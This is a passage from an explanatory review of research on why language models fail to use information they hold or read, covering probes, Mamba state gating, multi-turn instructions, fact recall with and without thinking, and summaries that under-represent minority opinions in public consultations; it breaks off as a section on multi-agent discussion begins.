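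Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built an error predictor from the prompt, the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions about cybersecurity and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. On the open-ended questions, one model's answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The multiple-choice result is therefore more informative, and it shows that hidden states help slightly.

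*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain in accuracy of about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt in small models. The paper also explains why a model's decisions should be easier to read from its hidden states than the truth of its answers. A model that refuses to answer must have computed that refusal somewhere, but it need not represent whether an answer is true, which also depends on the world.

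A probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) found that, on standard tests, a probe could predict whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's hidden states as from the model's own. The paper suggests this is because models largely get the same questions right. A probe that recognises hard questions would score well without detecting any knowledge specific to the model being tested.

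How a probe is trained also matters. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models' wrong solutions to maths problems. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a predictor that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking.

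The team then compared solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable with solutions that another attempt would probably have got right. In the larger model, the correctness probe gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score 76% of the time. A probe that read the same hidden states but was trained differently did so 40% of the time, so neither ranking can be taken as evidence of how the model itself represents its mistakes.

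These objections apply less to the 2024 location probe. It can't identify which of 100 random pairs is the right one from the last token's hidden state unless the model has done some matching, and it can't infer the pair's position from the question's difficulty.

### Mamba, where the item was poorly stored

A transformer, the kind of model described so far, keeps a separate key and value for every token, so comment 117 remains available while the model writes. Mamba models work differently. Each layer keeps one state of fixed size and updates it as each token comes in:

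h(*t*) = A(*t*) · h(*t* − 1) + B(*t*) · x(*t*)

Here x(*t*) represents the new token, h(*t* − 1) is the old state, A(*t*) sets how much of the old state survives, and B(*t*) sets how much of the new token goes in. A gate computed from the token controls both. If the gate is wide open, the new token largely replaces the old state, and if it is nearly closed, the state barely changes. The model can't go back to the original text, so it loses anything the state doesn't store.

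In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) asked two Mamba models with 7 to 8 billion weights to look up a person's number in a long phone book. They named the person before the phone book instead of after it, so the models needed to keep only one number. Both models still did badly, even though this order removed most of the strain on the limited size of Mamba's state, which researchers usually blame for its poor recall. Writing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy.

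The probes used 20 possible professions instead of phone numbers. When the entry had no "target" label, the right profession was harder to read from the model's state and became readable only in later layers, so this is a representation failure.

Yarden and colleagues treat probe results as correlations, so they also changed the gates directly. They ran the same phone book with and without the label, and copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number between runs. With the gates from the labelled version, accuracy on the unlabelled version rose almost to the labelled level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the labelled version to the unlabelled level. Opening the gates further on those ten tokens made accuracy nearly perfect, and closing them reduced it to almost zero. The state therefore had room for the number, and the model could read it out once it was properly stored.

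Without the label, the model identified the right entry too late. A probe could detect that an entry was the right one after one or two layers with the label, but only after nearly ten without it, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then, many of the layers that needed to store the number had already processed it. The team used a simple artificial task and had to know the location of the right number to adjust its gates, so the experiment helps explain the failure but doesn't yet offer a practical fix. The explanation also can't account for failures in a pure transformer, though some current models combine attention layers with Mamba layers.

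### One request spread over several messages

A model can also go wrong in a short conversation that still contains every instruction. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions across several messages. They did this for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and maths. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the target, his hourly rate and the melting rate.

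Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 90% when they received the complete instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations. The scoring also understated the drop, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and the conversation ended in success as soon as one was right.

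Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, and some information might get lost. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single prompt as a bulleted list, which keeps the new wording but gives the model everything at once. If a model does well with both the original instruction and the list but badly in the conversation, the rewording can't be the cause. This control is particularly important when a search system supplies documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the split wording changed which documents the search returned, even though the meaning stayed the same. Part of the loss in that setting was therefore an access failure, but performance also fell in conversations without any search.

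Laban and colleagues measured a model's performance in its best conversations separately from the gap between its best and worst ones. The best performance declined only a little, but the gap grew much larger. The models could often solve the task from the pieces, but not reliably. They tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt after the user had supplied the real details.

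Simply having an earlier turn accounts for some of the loss. In Rodionov's experiment with an unrelated problem in the first turn, accuracy on the olympiad problems fell by 0.3 to 7.5 points. Laban and colleagues found a much larger drop, 25 points, though with different tasks and models. An early answer to the same problem probably does more harm than an answer to an unrelated problem, because it is similar to the answer the model needs and some of it is wrong.

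The loss persists in more recent tests. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compared complete and split instructions on five models and found gaps ranging from 13.7 points (Luna) to 22.4 points (Qwen). The models that did best with complete instructions did not always lose the least. Performance on tasks involving actions and database queries fell in all five models, while the losses in programming and maths varied more from model to model.

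All the user's messages were still in the input, so truncation or compaction can't explain these results. They look like use failures, but some may be retrieval failures, because nobody checked whether the models could recite the later details when they answered. If the officer first asks for a summary of the objections, then for every distinct ground, and then for the numbers, the model may keep revising a first draft that never mentioned the path. A new session with the comments and the complete request would remove that draft from the input.

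## When a model gives the typical answer, does it lack the rarer one?

A model asked to predict residents' objections without seeing any comments will probably name parking and traffic and leave out the rarer objection about the path. It may lack that objection or fail to recall it. Facts are a better first test of the difference than opinions, because researchers can check facts against a source, whereas it is hard to say what a complete answer about opinions would contain.

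In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts about which sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. They asked 32 models 1,094 such questions without giving them any documents, using only questions for which independent public sources supported both accounts. The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts for 52% of the questions, only one for 45%, and a wrong answer or neither account for 2%. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gave both accounts for about 5% of the questions on average.

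Recall was more complete when more documents supported the less common account. However, that pattern fits both explanations, since a rarely mentioned account could be missing from the weights or stored there but hard to retrieve. Distinguishing the two requires a test of storage that doesn't depend on the model answering the question.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues ran such a test by comparing how models complete a passage with how they answer bare questions, using WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The passage stops at the words "along with bassist". Of the four bare questions, two ask for the bassist and two, in reverse, ask for the band. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking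 and eight times without. The encoding test counted only answers without thinking, so that a model couldn't work the answer out.

The passage doesn't contain the name "Bobby Paterson", and a model is very unlikely to guess it. So if the model usually completes the passage with the name, the fact must be in its weights, and if it then fails on the bare question, the problem is recall. This test needs only the model's answers, so it works for commercial models whose internals are secret. Failing to complete the passage is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because it might have stored the fact in a form that the passage doesn't bring up.

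The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for six of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
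| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The remaining 1% or less are facts that a model failed to complete in the passage but answered with thinking, perhaps by inferring them from other facts.

The smallest Gemma model mostly lacks the facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight, which would give the 27-billion-weight Gemma 27 times the capacity of the smallest one. The larger Gemma models encode far more facts, but they also have more facts that they encode but fail to recall. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, and most of their errors are failures of recall.

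The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates the contrast between encoding and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of the two encoding tests but all four recall questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails the recall test on about 35% of the facts it encodes, or 17% if only the direct questions count. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so encoding may be much less complete for local or specialist knowledge. A model could easily have stored the founding of a Scottish band but nothing about bus stations and health centres in one English town.

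### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used visits to Wikipedia pages to separate rare facts from well-known ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding. The encoding gap was much larger in small models such as Gemma3-4B, so their mistakes on rare facts are more often due to the fact being missing.

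Reversing a question also makes recall harder, an effect researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reversed ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store these facts in both directions and fail only to recall them. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. This counts against the explanation that a model trained on "A is B" never stores the link from B to A.

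The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band, recall its bassist and match him to the question, which requires only the link from band to bassist. The fact is in the weights either way, but the model may be able to recall it only when given the band.

### How thinking recovers a fact

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that failed the encoding test. If thinking mainly helped models deduce answers or guess better, this difference should be smaller, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

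Extra attempts don't explain the gain either. With thinking, the models trained to reason were right more consistently across eight answers to each question. Greater variety would instead have increased the number of questions they got right only once or twice. The Gemma models, which were not trained to reason and were only prompted to do so step by step, became more varied and less consistent. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

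It is odd that thinking helps with a question like the one about the bassist, which involves no steps of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons by changing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning before it answered. They first replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of hard questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model evidently benefits from the computation that extra tokens allow, even when those tokens have no relevant content. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens on the first set and never matched that of real reasoning.

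The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the answer. The team extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the gain over repeated attempts. However, the model may invent some of those facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

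Current training may not make full use of this. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recall facts better when prompted to think step by step, though they don't need that prompt for maths or programming. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall facts better.

### What the first token reveals

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a similar cue on 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. The main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

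The cue corrected 40–50% of the errors in every model except the three weakest, where it corrected 22–33%. It also spoiled some answers that had been right, about 5% of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Three controls show that the gain depends on the cue being correct:

- A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average.
- A plausible but wrong first token, which the model itself had considered likely, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama-3.1 models tested.
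- A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed accuracy by less than one point in Llama-3.1-8B.

But a correct cue would also help someone who is guessing. A person who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well say "Paris" on learning that the name starts with P. To see how much of the gain reflects stored knowledge, Sok and colleagues divided the Llama-3.1 models' errors by whether the model could also correct them by reasoning without a cue, in at least one of 16 attempts.

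| Model | Cue corrects, if reasoning also can | Cue corrects, if reasoning cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.0% | 33.8% |

The cue and the reasoning evidently recover many of the same facts. This suggests that the models store those facts, but one correct answer in 16 attempts is a much looser standard than the majority that Calderon and colleagues required. These Llama models also reasoned only because a prompt told them to, and in the Gemma models that prompt had mainly made the answers more varied. Guessing could account for part of the difference between the columns, because a question with few plausible answers is easier to guess, both from a first letter and at least once in 16 attempts.

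Sok and colleagues tested more directly whether models were guessing. They paired questions of the same type, such as two about cities, and tried each question with its own correct first token and with the other question's. They matched the pairs so that the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the correct token was not among its leading candidates. If the first token only narrowed the options, the model should be equally confident continuing from either one. Four models were more confident after the correct token for 60–67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

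This is good evidence that the models had some information about the right answer, though not for most of these questions. A model would produce those figures if it recognised the correct start in 20–33% of cases and guessed at random in the others. A model also can't easily use this ability on its own. Llama-3.1-8B gained little from trying 36 possible first characters and choosing the continuation it was most confident in, because that was usually the one with its own wrong start.

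### Known answers that never appear

A model may fail to produce an answer it has stored, even after many attempts. *Inside-Out* drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a band's record label or a book's author. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer by hand and used a probe on the model's hidden states to score every candidate. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

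An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so most of these answers were probably rarer than that. A common association can make a model less likely to give the right answer. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. It gave "Volvo" 1.2% and never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

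The doubts about probes that predict whether an answer is right apply less here, because this probe compares answers to the same question and so can't succeed by detecting how hard the question is. But it only has to recognise the correct answer, not produce it, and in the Volvo example the question itself contains a strong hint. The experiment also used only one wording per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to produce such knowledge in a more suitable context, and thinking does help it produce some answers that ordinary sampling misses. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' tests, which allowed up to 100 attempts, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once. Some of the failures to voice the correct answer in *Inside-Out* may therefore be retrieval failures that a different prompt would fix.

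Strict marking can also make knowledge look lost. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions on which a model was marked right before specialised training and wrong afterwards. In 77% of cases, the new answer was marked wrong only because it was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

### When common knowledge replaces the input

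In the Volvo example, a common fact displaced a rarer one inside the weights. *Predictable Confabulations* mentions earlier work on this effect, called knowledge overshadowing, in which common facts suppress the recall of related but rarer ones. Common knowledge can also displace a rare detail that the model has just read.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Less is More*, found this in systems that compress text into a small number of hidden states instead of a written summary. One model, the compressor, turns the text into these "memory tokens", and a second, the decoder, reconstructs the text from them. When the source described a "blue-banded bee", the reconstruction kept the name with a 0.6-billion-weight compressor but changed it to "honey bee" with a 90-billion-weight one.

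The team measured how often this happens using passages with altered facts, such as one in which Einstein was born in France. They compressed and reconstructed each passage, then asked about the altered fact. The table shows how often the answer matched the passage rather than general knowledge, for passages compressed to a quarter, a sixteenth and a sixty-fourth of their length.

| Compressor | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
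|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 83% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 67% | 52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 83% | 82% | 62% |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 71% | 65% | 53% |

All of these systems used the same decoder, so the differences must come from the compressors. Compressors with 3 to 4 billion weights generally did as well as smaller ones or better. The largest ones did worse, even though LLaMA-3.2-90B reproduced more of the source's wording overall than the 3B version. Changing one word hardly affects a wording score, but that word may be all that distinguishes the passage from a typical one.

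Guo and colleagues suggest that larger compressors spread information over more directions in the memory tokens, which keeps plausible alternatives close to the source fact. Their suggestion is supported by the finding that removing the weakest directions made the reconstructions somewhat more faithful, though removing too many destroyed information about the source.

This is a representation failure. The compressor received the words "blue-banded bee" and the decoder wrote about a bee in the right place, but the memory tokens no longer specified the species clearly enough, so asking the decoder again won't restore the name. In a retrieval failure, the name is still in the input, and a question that includes it, or a shorter input, may help the model find it. The lost project decisions in Zahn and Chana's experiment can look the same in the output, but there a summary had dropped the unusual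 setting and the model later filled the gap with the usual one.

The result doesn't show that ordinary models misread rare details in a prompt, because a transformer that reads the council's file directly doesn't have to compress comment 117 into a few memory tokens. Most of the test passages also contradicted well-established facts, whereas an objection about a step-free path is merely less common than one about parking. If a council did use such a compressor, though, the reconstructed comment might be a fluent complaint about losing the car park, and an officer would notice the change only by comparing it with the original.

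## Why do summaries leave out minority opinions that were in the input?

The council's model read the comments directly, and all 200 fitted in its context window. The summary could still have lost the objection about the path just by being short. Suppose the officer had skipped the model and picked ten comments at random to stand for the rest. The chance that none of the twelve objections would be among them is

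(188 ÷ 200) × (187 ÷ 199) × … × (179 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.53.

This method isn't biased toward common views, yet it leaves out the objection slightly more than half the time. It would leave out a reason that 80 residents share only 0.5% of the time.

Even a short summary can include minority opinions, because one sentence can represent 80 comments. If residents gave nine distinct reasons in their comments, a ten-sentence summary could cover them all. Brevity therefore explains an omission only if the summary had no room for the omitted reason. But to show that models favour the majority, a study would need to compare their summaries with a selection of comments of the same length, chosen without regard to their content.

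### What counts as a fair summary

Researchers use different standards for how much space a summary should give the twelve objectors. One standard is proportional space. Twelve people out of 200 are 6%, so they would get 18 words of a 300-word summary. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) applies a version of this standard to news, measuring how far the mix of political leanings in a summary departs from the mix in its sources. It also scores summaries on equal space for each side. When the sides differ in size, no summary can fully meet both standards.

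A list can't give anyone 6% of an item, so a proportional standard for lists needs a threshold. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) takes its threshold from the theory of elections. If a list has *k* places for *n* people, a group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people with shared preferences deserves one place. The list fails if some other item would suit every member of such a group better than anything on the list suits any of them. With ten places for 200 residents, the threshold is twenty people, so the twelve objectors are too few to deserve a place. They would be enough if the list had 17 places.

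To compare lists, De and colleagues calculate

JR value = size of the largest group with such a complaint ÷ (*n* ÷ *k*).

JR stands for "justified representation". A list meets this standard if its JR value is below 1, and lists with lower values protect smaller groups. Any list with a value below 0.6 would protect the twelve objectors.

The team applied this to twelve panels where participants had proposed between 48 and 293 questions for experts, who had time for only 7 to 11. Lists written by GPT-4o had average values between 0.55 and 1.05, better than random selection on every panel. They also beat the human moderators' choices on ten panels, though negligibly on two of those. But GPT-4o averaged below 0.6 on only two panels, while an optimisation program that picked from the participants' own questions scored between 0.24 and 0.53 on all twelve. The model could therefore have protected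 smaller groups without a longer list.

The comparison favours the program because the program optimised the same score that the team used to judge it. The score also relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar lists. De and colleagues assumed that people like a question more when its embedding is closer to that of their own question. They did not ask the participants how much they liked the questions.

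A stricter standard requires a summary to mention every distinct position, however few people hold it. The officer's request sets this standard, and US law on federal rules comes close to it. According to *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written comments on proposed rules, anyone may comment and the agency must answer the significant points. A significant point can come from a single person. Deciding which positions are distinct is difficult, since a summary might list the step-free path as a separate ground or include it under "access".

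Researchers can also ask the people whose opinions were summarized whether they accept the summary. This avoids having to define positions, but an average approval rate can hide a small group's objections. If 188 residents approve of the summary and the twelve objectors don't, approval is still 94%. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether a summary meets any of these standards. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which uses 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule, argues that such scores can make a summary look valid without showing whether it represents the public.

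### A gap in all 18 models

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* is based on ratings of model-written summaries by members of the public. For its benchmark, DeliberationBank, the researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how to improve tipping. Five models then wrote 750 summaries, each covering a sample of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, rated a summary and compared it with a second one. They judged how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

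The team trained a small model on these judgments. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, it scores each quality from 0 to 1. The team then used it to score summaries by 18 models, whose overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and counted those who answered yes. Second, they used embeddings to find isolated opinions, with a measure called the local outlier factor:

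LOF = average density of opinions around the 20 nearest neighbours ÷ density around the opinion itself

A value well above 1 means that an opinion has fewer close neighbours than the opinions around it. For the tariffs question, the team took the most isolated tenth of opinions within each stance. For the AI question, they looked for isolated opinions within each of eight topics, and they later extended this method to all ten original questions, using 300 opinions per question.

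The table shows how much lower the minority scored on representativeness. As a control, the team also compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest.

| Group | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | – |
| Isolated opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Random opinions | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001 |

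Every model had a gap of between 0.031 and 0.040 on the ten questions. Stronger models evidently did not handle isolated opinions much better than weaker models did.

The judge's scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the raters' scale, so a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points on a five-point rating. Even a small average gap can include complete omissions. The gap would be about the same if 7% of the isolated opinions dropped from "fully represented" to "not represented" and the rest were unaffected.

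### Does a low score mean an omission?

The two definitions of a minority picked out largely different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. People who thought their view was unusual often wrote something ordinary, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do. The isolated opinions included a comment about using AI to help ferment kombucha and a prediction that tariffs would restart conversations about race. By a proportional standard, a summary of how AI has changed Americans' lives can reasonably leave out the kombucha comment. Neither definition is meant specifically to identify a group like the twelve objectors, who all make the same uncommon point.

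The judge is also imprecise. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the team tried, but most of the variation in individual ratings remains unexplained. If the judge tends to score vague or oddly worded opinions low, it would produce a gap even when the summary covered them.

The random control can't rule this out, because randomly chosen opinions are, on average, as clear and relevant as the others. It excludes only chance and group size as explanations. A better test would compare rare opinions with common ones that are equally short and vague, or have people with rare opinions rate the summaries. The gap in scores is consistent enough to be real, but it's less certain how much of it comes from views the summaries left out.

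### Canada's consultation on AI

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined the Canadian government's published summaries of a consultation on its AI strategy, which drew more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials sorted the responses with several language models, reviewed the results by hand at several stages, and used them in drafting a report. Mahajan compared the report's six-sentence summaries on education and trust with 2,496 and 2,757 responses in English, respectively. Mahajan was concerned about "manufactured consensus", where a summary appears to show broad agreement because it omits dissent.

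The coverage of respondent *i* is the similarity between that person's response and the closest sentence in the summary:

c(*i*) = max cos(e(*i*), s(*j*)), over all summary sentences *j*.

Here e(*i*) and s(*j*) are the embeddings of the response and the sentence, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Average coverage was 0.514 on education and 0.533 on trust. When Mahajan replaced the six sentences with six randomly chosen responses, it rose to 0.565 and 0.579. The official summaries therefore scored lower than the random responses, but the responses had an advantage, because a whole response can contain much more than one sentence and is likely to resemble other responses in style.

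Mahajan counts respondents as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average, which was true of 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. We can learn little from these totals, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line, however good the summary is. The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan grouped the responses by similarity and had a model name the groups, some of which appear here.

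| Topic | Group | Respondents | Excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6 |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3 |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7 |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0 |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1 |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2 |
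| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0 |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7 |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0 |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among critics of AI. This holds for most groups, but people sceptical of AI in education were almost fully covered, while half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation was left out. Group size doesn't explain the pattern either. On trust, the three smallest groups had the three highest exclusion rates, but on education the largest group, opposition to AI, had the second-highest.

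A high exclusion rate also doesn't prove that the summary omitted the view. One of the six sentences on trust is about strong scepticism and strict regulation, yet 88% of the group expressing distrust count as excluded. Mahajan acknowledges that the score can't distinguish omission from fair generalisation. For example, "concerns about job displacement" differs somewhat from "AI will destroy the teaching profession" but still covers the point.

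The education summary contained only 13% of the key phrases in the responses, although 77% of its own key phrases came from them. Mahajan considers this inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the responses contained 2,272 different key phrases and the summary only 30, so even a faithful summary of that length would take most of its phrases from the responses and still leave out most of theirs.

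Because officials reviewed the sorting and used it to draft the report, the audit can't show whether a model or a person dropped a particular view. It does suggest that how people write affects how well their views are covered. Short responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, and assertive responses about 0.02 higher. DeliberationBank suggests that people who consider their view unusual may be overlooked partly because they express it with less confidence. Mahajan's data don't support that, since hedged responses had slightly better coverage than others.

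Models may also be biased towards certain kinds of argument. In *DOCKET*, 60% of the claims in model-written comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Under 1% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. If the same bias affected their summaries, a comment about a mother who can't manage the steps on Station Road would be more likely to be left out. That remains to be tested, because the models in this benchmark wrote their own comments rather than summaries.

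### Does the order of the comments matter?

If models use the start of an input best, a summary should lean towards whatever comes first. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested this with 40 sets of news articles about abortion. Each set contained one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short, neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders.

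Summaries were closer in meaning to an article when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in two texts. The second and third positions did not differ. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or of whether the article supported the summary's claims. The experiment therefore shows a shift in emphasis towards the first article but doesn't show that any view disappeared. A complete omission was also unlikely because there were only three articles and the prompt asked for all sides.

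Broader tests found no such effect. Huang and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models news articles from the left, centre and right in four orders, and the order made no significant difference to the quality or fairness of the summaries. DeliberationBank tracked how well two models covered comments at each position in lists of 500 and 1,000, and coverage varied by position with no consistent trend. Those lists are much more like the council's file than three news articles are.

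Position bias also wouldn't single out minority views, unless their comments happened to be in positions the model tends to miss. But anything that makes a model miss comments, whether position or similar text nearby, is more likely to keep a view out of the summary if it has few supporters. If each comment independently had a 10% chance of leading the model to mention its view, a view with 80 comments would almost certainly reach the summary, while one with 12 would do so 72% of the time and one with 2 only 19%.

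A model could therefore under-represent minority opinions without any tendency to favour the majority, just by missing many comments. In a single summary, this retrieval failure would look the same as the omission of a point that the model had found but treated as minor.

### Deciding what to include before writing

If models drop minority opinions when choosing what to include as they write, making that choice beforehand should help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. A model with 72 billion weights read each review and recorded whether it was positive or negative about aspects such as plot, script and pacing. A formula then combined these records, and a second model turned the result into a paragraph.

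The formula, called belief merging, looks for an overall description of the film that disagrees with the reviews as little as possible:

D(ω) = *f*(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here ω is a possible description, such as "good plot, weak script", and K₁ to Kₙ are the records from the *n* reviews. d counts the disagreements between a description and a record, and *f* combines those counts into one total. The method picks the description with the lowest total, or averages the descriptions if several tie.

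The table compares this with a method in which a model receives all the reviews with instructions to merge them while writing. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they covered the reviewers' opinions ("coverage") and showed their disagreements ("contrast").

| Writing model | Coverage, merged while writing | Coverage, merged first | Contrast, merged while writing | Contrast, merged first |
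|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The Llama models improved greatly, while the Qwen models barely changed and GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is combining opinions, not writing about them. The Llama results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the new method changed two things at once. A much larger model read the reviews, and the writing model received a short list instead of the full reviews. Either change could have helped a small model that couldn't handle the original input. Some of the summaries that Llama models wrote directly from the reviews were incomplete or garbled, so choosing which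 opinions to include wasn't their only problem.

The method might not help the twelve objectors either. If *f* simply adds up the disagreements and the aspects are independent, the best description matches the majority view on each aspect. If two reviewers like a plot and one doesn't, "good plot" produces one disagreement and "bad plot" produces two, so the best description is "good plot". The list of aspects is also fixed in advance. If a council's list contained only parking, traffic, building height and housing, the model writing the summary would never receive the objection about the path, and the problem would be one of access rather than selection.

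### When models discuss an issue with each other

Some systems have several language-model agents discuss a question before they settle on an answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts survive such discussions. They split 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short facts, and GPT-5 marked those whose omission could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then discussed the issue with the others for three rounds.

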